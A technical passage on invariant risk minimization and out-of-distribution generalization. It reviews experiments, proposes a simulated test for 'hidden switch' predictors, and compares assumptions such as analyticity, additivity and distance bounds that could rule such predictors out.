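The results for PACS and VLCS fit a hidden switch and other explanations equally well. A network that ignores unstable features only on familiar images would do about as well as ERM on paintings. But with $\lambda=1$ and a low training loss, the penalty may have had almost no effect, in which case IRMv1 and ERM trained nearly the same network. Painting styles may also make animals harder to recognize without reversing any correlation. Accuracy on DomainBed and on these two collections therefore doesn't show whether there is a switch.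 Comparing individual predictions would be more informative, because if IRM had produced a switch, its network would depend less on the background than the ERM network on the training styles but make the same background-dependent mistakes on the new style.

### Shortcuts in text

The strongest recent results in favour of IRM come from text classification. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues built unstable features into three data sets of roughly 90,000 to 130,000 texts each: book reviews, news articles and film descriptions. In the first of three setups, they inserted words that agreed with the label 70% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other. In the second, a hidden variable influenced both the label and the inserted words. In the third, they selected texts so that an existing feature lined up with the label. At test time, they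 completely reversed the relation between the unstable features and the label.

IRM had higher test accuracy than ERM in all nine combinations, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. On data like the training data, its accuracy was 2.2 to 11.7 points lower, as expected when a predictor gives up a useful but unstable feature.

The classifier that Grunenwald and colleagues trained could not learn a hidden switch. A pretrained language model, DistilBERT, turned each text into 768 numbers, and the researchers kept it fixed to isolate the effect of the objective. They trained only a linear classifier on top, which gives each number the same weight for all texts. The test texts also contain the same kinds of shortcut as the training texts, but related differently to the label. Two environments were enough, perhaps because the researchers had varied only one unstable feature. The linear theorem requires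 more environments than unstable dimensions, and natural texts from different sources can differ in many ways at once.

Earlier work that they review fits this explanation. Dranker and colleagues (2021) tested IRM on judging whether one sentence follows from another. They found little benefit when the environments were natural genres of text, but IRM did better when they constructed environments that differed in how common a known bias was.

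In *Against All Likelihood* (November 2026), Lopez-Paz, one of the inventors of IRM, writes that the empirical evidence that IRM is better than ERM "was limited". He says this is because a label carries only a few bits of information, which leaves the choice between mechanisms largely undetermined, and because the IRM problem is hard to optimize. He now looks for invariance in the longer outputs of language models by comparing a model's answers to the same question in different contexts.

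His assessment fairly summarizes the benchmark results, but of the three works he cites for it, only the DomainBed comparison is mainly experimental. The papers by Rosenfeld and colleagues and by Kamath and colleagues mainly prove that bad solutions exist, which is weak evidence about what a trained network does. Lopez-Paz also points out that ordinary training can produce something like a hidden switch. A network that adds three-digit binary numbers correctly might follow the right algorithm for those and do something else for longer ones, because the training objective does not constrain it there. Unreliable behaviour on unfamiliar inputs therefore does not prove that an invariance penalty has hidden anything.

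### An experiment that could tell

To detect a network that ignores the background near its training data but relies on it far away, an experimenter has to change only the background, in both regions. Simulated data make this possible. One could draw latent features from the Gaussian model, render them as images with a known program, and train a network on the images alone.

Ten environmental dimensions and twenty training environments would be a reasonable size. Twenty environments are enough to rule out the linear failure, and with unit variances and $\epsilon=5$, only about one training point in four million falls outside its own ball, which has a radius of 7.1. The environments' means should have a length of about 2 and share a common direction $u$, so that ERM relies on the background. They should also be close enough together that a separate classifier can't reliably identify an image's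 environment. Otherwise the network could pass the IRM test on familiar inputs the same way it could with the marked cameras. Fresh examples at every training step would prevent memorization.

After training, the experimenter renders pairs of images with the same invariant features and opposite backgrounds, $ru$ and $-ru$, and records the difference in log-odds at each distance $r$. Backgrounds with $r=3$ are familiar and those with $r=12$ lie outside all the balls. The possible outcomes look quite different:

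| Kind of network | Difference at $r=3$ | Difference at $r=12$ |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant | none | none |
| Small leftover weight on the background | small | four times as large |
| Hidden switch | none | as large as for ERM |
| ERM | large | four times as large |

The values for a leftover weight and for ERM assume that the log-odds are linear in the background. Real networks will depart from this, so the experiment needs two comparison networks, one trained with ERM on the same data and one trained on images whose backgrounds are independent of the label. The second shows how much an unfamiliar background changes a network's output when the background did not help predict the label in training. A ReLU network that takes the latent features directly is exactly linear far enough out along any line, and training on nearby data leaves its slope there largely undetermined. Some difference at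 $r=12$ is therefore likely in any case, so the test is whether its sign matches that of ERM's difference. If IRM has hidden the network's use of the background, the signs should match in nearly every training run. If the difference merely reflects unfamiliarity, they should match in about half. With 20 runs, 15 or more matches would occur by chance about 2% of the time.

The runs should also vary in their starting point, with some beginning from random weights, some from the ERM network and some from the network that never used the background. If a switch appears only in runs that start from the ERM network, that would suggest that the penalty cancels the background's influence near the training data but leaves it in place elsewhere. It would be more surprising if a switch also developed from the network that never used the background, because almost nothing in the training data favors one.

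## Assumptions that exclude these predictors

The hidden switch and the marked-camera predictor fit the training data at least as well as the optimal invariant predictor, so only an assumption can exclude them. Researchers have proposed assumptions about the environments, the latent variables, the functions and the size of the shift.

### Invariance that carries over to new environments

Toyota and Fukumizu (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization*, study the exact IRM problem with nonlinear featurizers. They split the input into two parts, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and consider every environment in which the label has the same distribution given $x_1$. The second part may depend on the label in any way. They prove that, under four conditions, the IRM solution has the smallest possible worst-case risk over all these environments.

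Three of the conditions are mild. For regression, the training environments must together cover all values of $x_1$, the feature space must have at least as many dimensions as $x_1$, and the density of the label must change continuously with $x_1$. The fourth condition is that every continuous featurizer that is invariant across the training environments must be invariant across all environments, including the unseen ones.

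The proof first shows that the best prediction from $x_1$ alone is worst-case optimal. For any environment there is another with the same $x_1$ and $Y$ but with $x_2$ drawn independently, where $x_2$ can't improve any prediction. It then shows that a featurizer that is invariant in every environment can depend only on $x_1$. Suppose its output for the same ambiguous animal differs between grass and sand. In one possible environment, every such animal on grass is a cow and every one on sand is a camel, and in another the labels are swapped. The output for grass then corresponds to "cow" in the first environment and "camel" in the second, so the featurizer is not invariant. Under the fourth condition, IRM can therefore choose only among functions of $x_1$, and the best of these is the worst-case optimum.

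This is compatible with Theorem 6.1 because the theorem's fourth condition fails in this case. Let $x_1=z_c$ and $x_2=z_e$, and truncate the Gaussians so that every training background lies in the covered region. The featurizer with the gradual gate is continuous and equals $(z_c,0)$ on all training inputs, so it is invariant in training. It depends on $z_e$ outside the covered region, so it is not invariant everywhere. Similarly, in the camera example, the background and the mark together are invariant for cameras A and B but not for C.

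The fourth condition also requires the training environments to cover the entire joint input space, which is much more coverage than the condition on $x_1$ suggests. The argument for this is not in the paper. Suppose the training supports leave out even a small ball of inputs $(x_1,x_2)$. Let $b(x)$ be a continuous function that is positive inside this ball and zero elsewhere, and let the featurizer output $x_1+b(x)v$ for some fixed nonzero vector $v$. This output equals $x_1$ on every training input but changes with $x_2$ inside the ball, so the condition fails.

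Even full coverage does not exclude these predictors. Suppose the labels $y=\pm1$ are balanced and one background feature has variance 1 and mean $y$ in one environment and $1.5y$ in the other. A new feature equals 1 if the background feature is between 0.75 and 1.75 or below about $-3.3$, and 0 otherwise. With the endpoints tuned slightly, its probability of being 1 is 37% given $y=1$ and 4.8% given $y=-1$ in both environments. It is informative and exactly invariant, so adding it to $z_c$ lowers the risk without violating the IRM constraint. In a new environment with mean $4y$, the background feature is correlated with the label in the same direction as before, but more strongly. The new feature is then 1 for about 1% of inputs with $y=1$ and 76% of those with $y=-1$, so it indicates the wrong label.

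The feature does not need jumps. Shrinking the interval toward its midpoint while moving the lower cutoff outward gives nested sets, and a continuous feature with these level sets is also invariant. In the Gaussian model, the fourth condition fails for every finite number of training environments. With $E$ distinct environments there are $2E$ probabilities to control, and enough small intervals can control them all because the $2E$ densities are linearly independent.

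Toyota and Fukumizu acknowledge that the condition does not hold in general. They cite sufficient conditions only for linear causal models, and they call the feasibility of the condition an unsolved problem for every method based on invariance. Their theorem shows that exact IRM is safe if the condition holds, but it gives no way to establish the condition for a nonlinear problem.

### Recovering the latent variables first

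A second remedy is to identify the latent variables, then predict from only those that cause the label. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2021) identifies them using a factorized prior, which assumes that the latent variables are independent of one another given the label and the environment.

The idea behind such identification results is easiest to follow for inputs without noise, $x=f(z)$. Write $u$ for a combination of label and environment, and suppose that each latent variable has an exponential-family distribution given $u$, with statistics $T_i$ and parameters $\lambda_i(u)$. For a Gaussian, $T_i(z_i)$ consists of $z_i$ and $z_i^2$. The density of $x$ involves the derivative of $f$, but this factor is the same for every $u$ and cancels in a ratio:

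$$\log\frac{p(x\mid u)}{p(x\mid u_0)}=\sum_i\big(\lambda_i(u)-\lambda_i(u_0)\big)^\top T_i(z_i)+\text{constant}.$$

With unlimited data, the left-hand side is known at every training input. If the parameters vary in enough independent directions, these equations determine the statistics up to a linear map. Under further conditions, the independence of the latent variables reduces the remaining ambiguity to reordering the variables and transforming each one separately.

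In the Gaussian model of Rosenfeld and colleagues, the invariant features do not vary enough for this. Their distribution depends on the label but not on the environment, so the ratios depend on them only through $\mu_c^\top z_c$, which is all the optimal invariant predictor uses. If the variances are equal and there are more than $d_e$ environments in general position, the ratios between environments determine $z_e$ up to an affine map. Subtracting the part due to $z_e$ from the ratios between labels then gives $\mu_c^\top z_c$.

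So identification can rule out use of the background on training inputs, which the IRM constraint cannot. It also excludes the exact version of the camera example, in which the mark always indicates the correct camera, because such a mark violates the requirement that all members of an exponential family have the same support. If the mark is nearly perfect, the method has to separate it from the background and then reject both. Testing whether the label's distribution given the selected variables is invariant would not reliably reject them, because the background and the mark together nearly pass that test.

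Selecting only the label's causes is a further assumption. Two independent causes of a binary label become dependent once the label is known, so the factorized prior does not allow them. In the Gaussian model, $z_c$ is an effect of the label, so a rule that keeps only causes would discard the animal's features if it correctly identified the causal direction.

Identification does not constrain the encoder outside the training support. The ratio above is known only where inputs occur, so an encoder that recovers $z_c$ there can mix $z_c$ with the background elsewhere. The alternative map $f'$, under which a camel on an unfamiliar background looks like a cow, gives the same training data as $f$. With untruncated Gaussians, the support is the whole space, so infinite data would rule out $f'$. But a sample of $n$ points contains any evidence against $f'$ with probability at most $np$, as in the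 Rosenfeld construction.

### Linear and additive functions

The most direct way to control how a predictor behaves outside the support is to restrict which functions are allowed. Requiring ordinary smoothness is not enough. Rounding off the corners of the gradual gate with functions such as $e^{-1/t}$ makes it infinitely differentiable but leaves it exactly zero on the covered region.

Linearity excludes both the gate and the camera predictor. For the camera predictor, the weaker assumption of additivity is enough. Code a green background as $b=1$ and a sandy one as $b=-1$, and the marks of A and B as $m=1$ and $m=-1$. The correct log-odds given background and mark are

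$$b\,(1.79+0.41\,m),$$

which no sum of a function of $b$ and a function of $m$ can reproduce.

An additive function of two variables satisfies $\rho(x_1,x_2)=\rho(x_1,0)+\rho(0,x_2)-\rho(0,0)$. Data in which at most one variable is nonzero therefore determine the function at every combination of the observed values, but not at new values of either variable.

In the Rosenfeld construction, the log-odds are already the sum of a function of $z_c$ and a function of $z_e$, so assuming additivity between these two groups excludes nothing. Assuming additivity across all single features does exclude the gate based on distance, since a distance combines all coordinates, but it still allows a separate gate for each coordinate. In the running example with 100 dimensions, suppose each gate opens only when its coordinate exceeds 7 in absolute value. At most about three in ten million training points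 open a gate. A test environment with a mean of 2 in every coordinate lies far outside the balls, but only about three in 100,000 of its points open one. So additivity protects against small shifts in many coordinates, but not against a large shift in one. The additivity also has to hold in the latent features, and the learner is given only $x$.

### Noise inside the function

Regression models usually add noise after applying a function, as in $Y=g(X)+\eta$. Engression, a method by Shen and Meinshausen, instead assumes noise before the nonlinearity, $Y=g(X+\eta)$. Šola, Shen and Bühlmann (2026), in *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions*, explain that such noise carries the argument of $g$ beyond the observed range of $X$. If $g$ is strictly increasing, the $\alpha$-quantile of $Y$ at $X=x$ is

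$$g\big(x+Q_\alpha(\eta)\big),$$

where $Q_\alpha(\eta)$ is the $\alpha$-quantile of the noise. The distribution of labels at $x$ therefore contains information about $g$ on both sides of $x$. Fitting only the mean of $Y$ would lose most of it, so engression fits the whole conditional distribution.

Suppose $X$ is uniform on $[0,2]$ and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation 0.5. At $x=2$, the 97.7% quantile of the labels equals $g(3)$. But only about 0.2% of training points have an argument of $g$ above 3, and only one in 560,000 has an argument above 4. In practice, the method can estimate $g$ only a few noise standard deviations beyond the range of the training inputs.

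The assumption can be false even when the training data are consistent with it. If $\xi$ is Gaussian in the earlier one-variable example, $Y=X+\xi$ on $[0,2]$, then $g(X+\eta)$ with $g$ the identity produces exactly the same data, so engression would continue the straight line. If the noise is instead added after the function is applied, and the function bends upward past 2 to $x+10$, that prediction has a mean squared error of about 100. Data cannot confirm the assumption, though they can contradict it, for instance if the spread of the labels is constant while their mean curves.

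Šola and colleagues extend the idea to interactions. In their training data only one variable is active at a time, as when a laboratory has tested drugs singly and wants to predict combinations. In the usual model, an interaction such as $c\,x_1x_2$ is zero in all these data, so $c$ can be anything. Their model is

$$Y=\sum_j f_j(X_j)+\sum_k g_k\big(\beta_k^\top X+h_k(\varepsilon)\big),$$

with a single Gaussian noise variable $\varepsilon$. They require the second sum to be strictly monotone in $\varepsilon$. Matching all the quantiles along each axis then identifies the directions $\beta_k$ and the functions, under further conditions, and so the response to every combination of values observed singly. They add that their neural-network implementation does not enforce all the assumptions of the theory, and neither does that of engression.

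The assumption helps less in the cows and camels example, because a binary label has only a single probability to match instead of a set of quantiles. The assumption still restricts that probability to an average of $g$ over the noise. If the noise is Gaussian, this average is an analytic function of $x$ for any $g$.

### Analytic functions

A function is analytic if its Taylor series at each point converges to it nearby. If two analytic functions on a connected domain agree on a ball, they agree everywhere on the domain. All their derivatives match at the edge of the region where they agree, so they have the same Taylor series there and must also agree just beyond the edge. An analytic background term that is exactly zero on the covered region must therefore be zero everywhere, so assuming analyticity excludes every gate that is exactly closed on the training data.

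A gate that is almost closed remains possible. In the running example, replace the gate by

$$a(z_e)=\frac{1}{1+\exp(40-20u)},\qquad u=\frac{\|z_e\|^2}{100}.$$

This gate is analytic. On training data, $u$ is close to 1 and the gate's average value is at most two millionths, so no realistic training sample would distinguish it from a gate that is always closed. From $u=2.5$ onward, the gate is above 0.9999, so the predictor uses the background fully. The gate is a rescaled tanh unit applied to the squared length of $z_e$. Every network with tanh units is analytic in its inputs, so analyticity alone is a very weak restriction on networks.

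Excluding approximate agreement takes a quantitative assumption. A holomorphic function is one with a derivative in the complex sense, and one can require the function to extend holomorphically, with bounded size, to a fixed region around the real inputs. In one variable, the usual region is an ellipse in the complex plane with foci at $-1$ and 1 and a size parameter $\rho$. Suppose two functions are at most 1 in absolute value inside this ellipse and differ by at most $\delta$ on $[-1,1]$. By a classical theorem, their difference at a point $\omega$ between 1 and the edge of the ellipse is at most

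$$2^\theta\,\delta^{1-\theta},\qquad \theta=\frac{\log\big(\omega+\sqrt{\omega^2-1}\big)}{\log\rho}.$$

With $\rho=4$ and $\delta=0.0001$, the functions differ by at most 0.014 at $\omega=1.25$. At $\omega=2$, close to the end of the ellipse at 2.125, the bound is 1.2, which is of little use for functions no larger than 1.

Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026), in *Into the Danger Zone*, prove a guarantee of this kind for functions of many variables, even infinitely many. Their training inputs are uniform on $[-1,1]$ in each variable, and the test inputs may have any distribution on a larger box. They describe the target function by a number $b_i$ for each variable, which is small if the function is very smooth in that variable, and a budget $\varepsilon$ for how far the function extends into the complex numbers. With $m$ training points and no noise, the largest test error falls like $m^{1-1/p}$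 up to logarithms, provided that the $b_i$ decay fast enough and the box is not too wide. For a box with the same half-width $\omega$ in every variable, the limit is

$$\omega<\tfrac12\,(r+r^{-1}),\qquad r=\Big(1+\frac{\varepsilon}{\sum_i b_i}\Big)^{p/(2-p)}.$$

For example, let $\varepsilon$ be seven times the sum of the $b_i$. With $p=1/2$, the error falls like $1/m$ on boxes up to 1.25 times as wide as the training box. Raising $p$ to $2/3$ allows boxes up to 1.59 times as wide, but the error then falls only like $1/\sqrt m$.

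The proof bounds the largest difference between two candidate functions on the test box by a factor times their average difference in training. For the polynomials that Adcock and colleagues use, this factor is at most $\sqrt k$, where $k$ limits the number of terms. A candidate that is accurate in training is then fairly accurate on the test box too, provided that some polynomial in the class approximates the target well in both places. For polynomials of degree $n$ in one dimension, the factor is up to about $n\,(\omega+\sqrt{\omega^2-1})^n$. With $\omega=1.25$ and $n=10$ this is about 10,000, so small errors in the labels can become large outside the training interval.

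If every label is off by at most $\chi$, the guarantee's bound for $p=1/2$ is proportional to $\chi^{2/3}$. A function in this class therefore can't match the target to within a tiny error in training and then differ from it by a large fixed amount inside the permitted box.

Adcock and colleagues call holomorphy a strong assumption. It holds for the solutions of many differential equations as functions of their parameters, which is where they expect to apply the theory. No comparable result is known for the probability that a photograph shows a cow. Their estimator is also generally impractical to compute, and the hidden layers of their networks can use only specially chosen weights. The assumption would not help with the marked cameras either, because $b\,(1.79+0.41\,m)$ is a polynomial, and so holomorphic everywhere.

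### Bounding the distance to the test environment

Instead of restricting the functions, one can assume that the test environment is close to a training environment. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, propose a method that chooses among three kinds of invariance, according to which one a predictive representation can most nearly satisfy. They bound its test risk by

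$$R_{\text{test}}\ \le\ \max_{e}\hat R_e+L_w\,d(\text{test},\text{training})+\xi_n,$$

where $\hat R_e$ is the observed risk in training environment $e$, and $L_w$ limits how fast the classifier's output changes with the features. The distance $d$ measures how much the mechanisms that generate the data differ between the test environment and the nearest training environment. The last term, $\xi_n$, covers sampling error and any remaining violation of the chosen invariance.

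The proof has gaps. It multiplies the distance by a constant that depends on the featurizer, then drops that constant in the next line, even though a featurizer with a steep gate would make it large. An earlier step bounds the change in risk by the change in the features alone, which ignores changes in how the features relate to the label. The camera predictor with flips is a counterexample to that step. It outputs 0.8 half the time and 0.2 half the time in cameras A and B, and also in a camera C that carries A's mark, but its log loss rises from 0.50 in A and B to 1.33 in C. A corollary about the limit of infinite data also treats the upper bound as if it were the actual test risk.

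A bound of this general form is easy to prove, however. Any predictor's error rates in two environments differ by at most the total variation distance between the environments. In the coloured digits example, the shift is large. Colour is wrong for 20% of the images in the closer training environment and for 90% at test, and nothing else changes, so the distance is 0.7. The rule based on the digit errs on 25% of images in every environment, but its bound is 25% + 70% = 95%. For the rule based on colour, the bound is 20% + 70% = 90%, which is exactly its test error. The colour rule therefore has the lower bound, even though its test error is much higher.

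The distance depends only on the environments, so it includes the full change in the background even when the predictor ignores the background. IRM is meant for cases where the background changes a lot, and in those cases the distance term exceeds any improvement a good predictor could make in the other terms. Adcock and colleagues make a similar objection to bounds based on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one has to move probability to turn one distribution into another. When a uniform distribution on $[0,1]^d$ widens to $[0,1+\delta]^d$, this distance grows like $\delta\sqrt d$, and more training data would not reduce it.

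A bound that takes the predictor into account can do better. In the Gaussian model with equal variances, suppose the log-odds change by at most $K$ when the background moves by one unit. Moving the mean from $\mu_e$ to $\mu'$ then changes the logistic risk by at most

$$K\,\|\mu'-\mu_e\|.$$

The optimal invariant predictor has $K=0$, so its risk does not change however far the background moves. In the earlier example with three environments and the test mean $-(\mu_1+\mu_2+\mu_3)$, ERM has $K=20.3$ and the nearest training mean is 40.7 away. The bound is about 830, compared with a log loss of 0.69 for always predicting a probability of one half. But the inequality requires a value of $K$ that also holds between the training data and the test data. The Rosenfeld construction has $K=0$ throughout the covered region and a large $K$ beyond it, and measurements on training inputs would not detect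 the large $K$.

On their version of the coloured digits, Behnam and Wang's method reached 45.2% test accuracy, against 27.2% for ERM and 21.3% for IRM. This does not show that the method avoids the problem, because guessing would give about 50% and they chose the penalty weight by test accuracy.

### The assumptions compared

| Assumption | What it excludes | Can training data check it? |
|---|---|---|
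| Every featurizer that is invariant in training is invariant everywhere | Both the hidden switch and the camera predictor | They can refute it, for example through a gap in the joint support, but not confirm it |
| Latent variables are independent given label and environment, and vary enough | Use of unstable features on training inputs, if the selection step works; not a switch outside the support | Partly, and only on the support |
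| Linear featurizer, with more environments than unstable dimensions | The hidden switch and the camera predictor | Only on the support |
| Additive effects of single features | The camera predictor, and switches triggered by many small shifts; not by one large shift | Only for combinations that occur in training |
| Noise enters before an increasing function | Rules that diverge within a few noise standard deviations of the data | They can refute it but not confirm it |
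| Analytic functions | Exact agreement followed by divergence; not near agreement, and not the camera predictor | No |
| Holomorphic functions with a known bound on a known complex region | Near agreement followed by a large divergence within a limited range; not the camera predictor | No |
| The test environment is close to a training environment | Large shifts, rather than any particular predictor | No, this requires data from the test environment |
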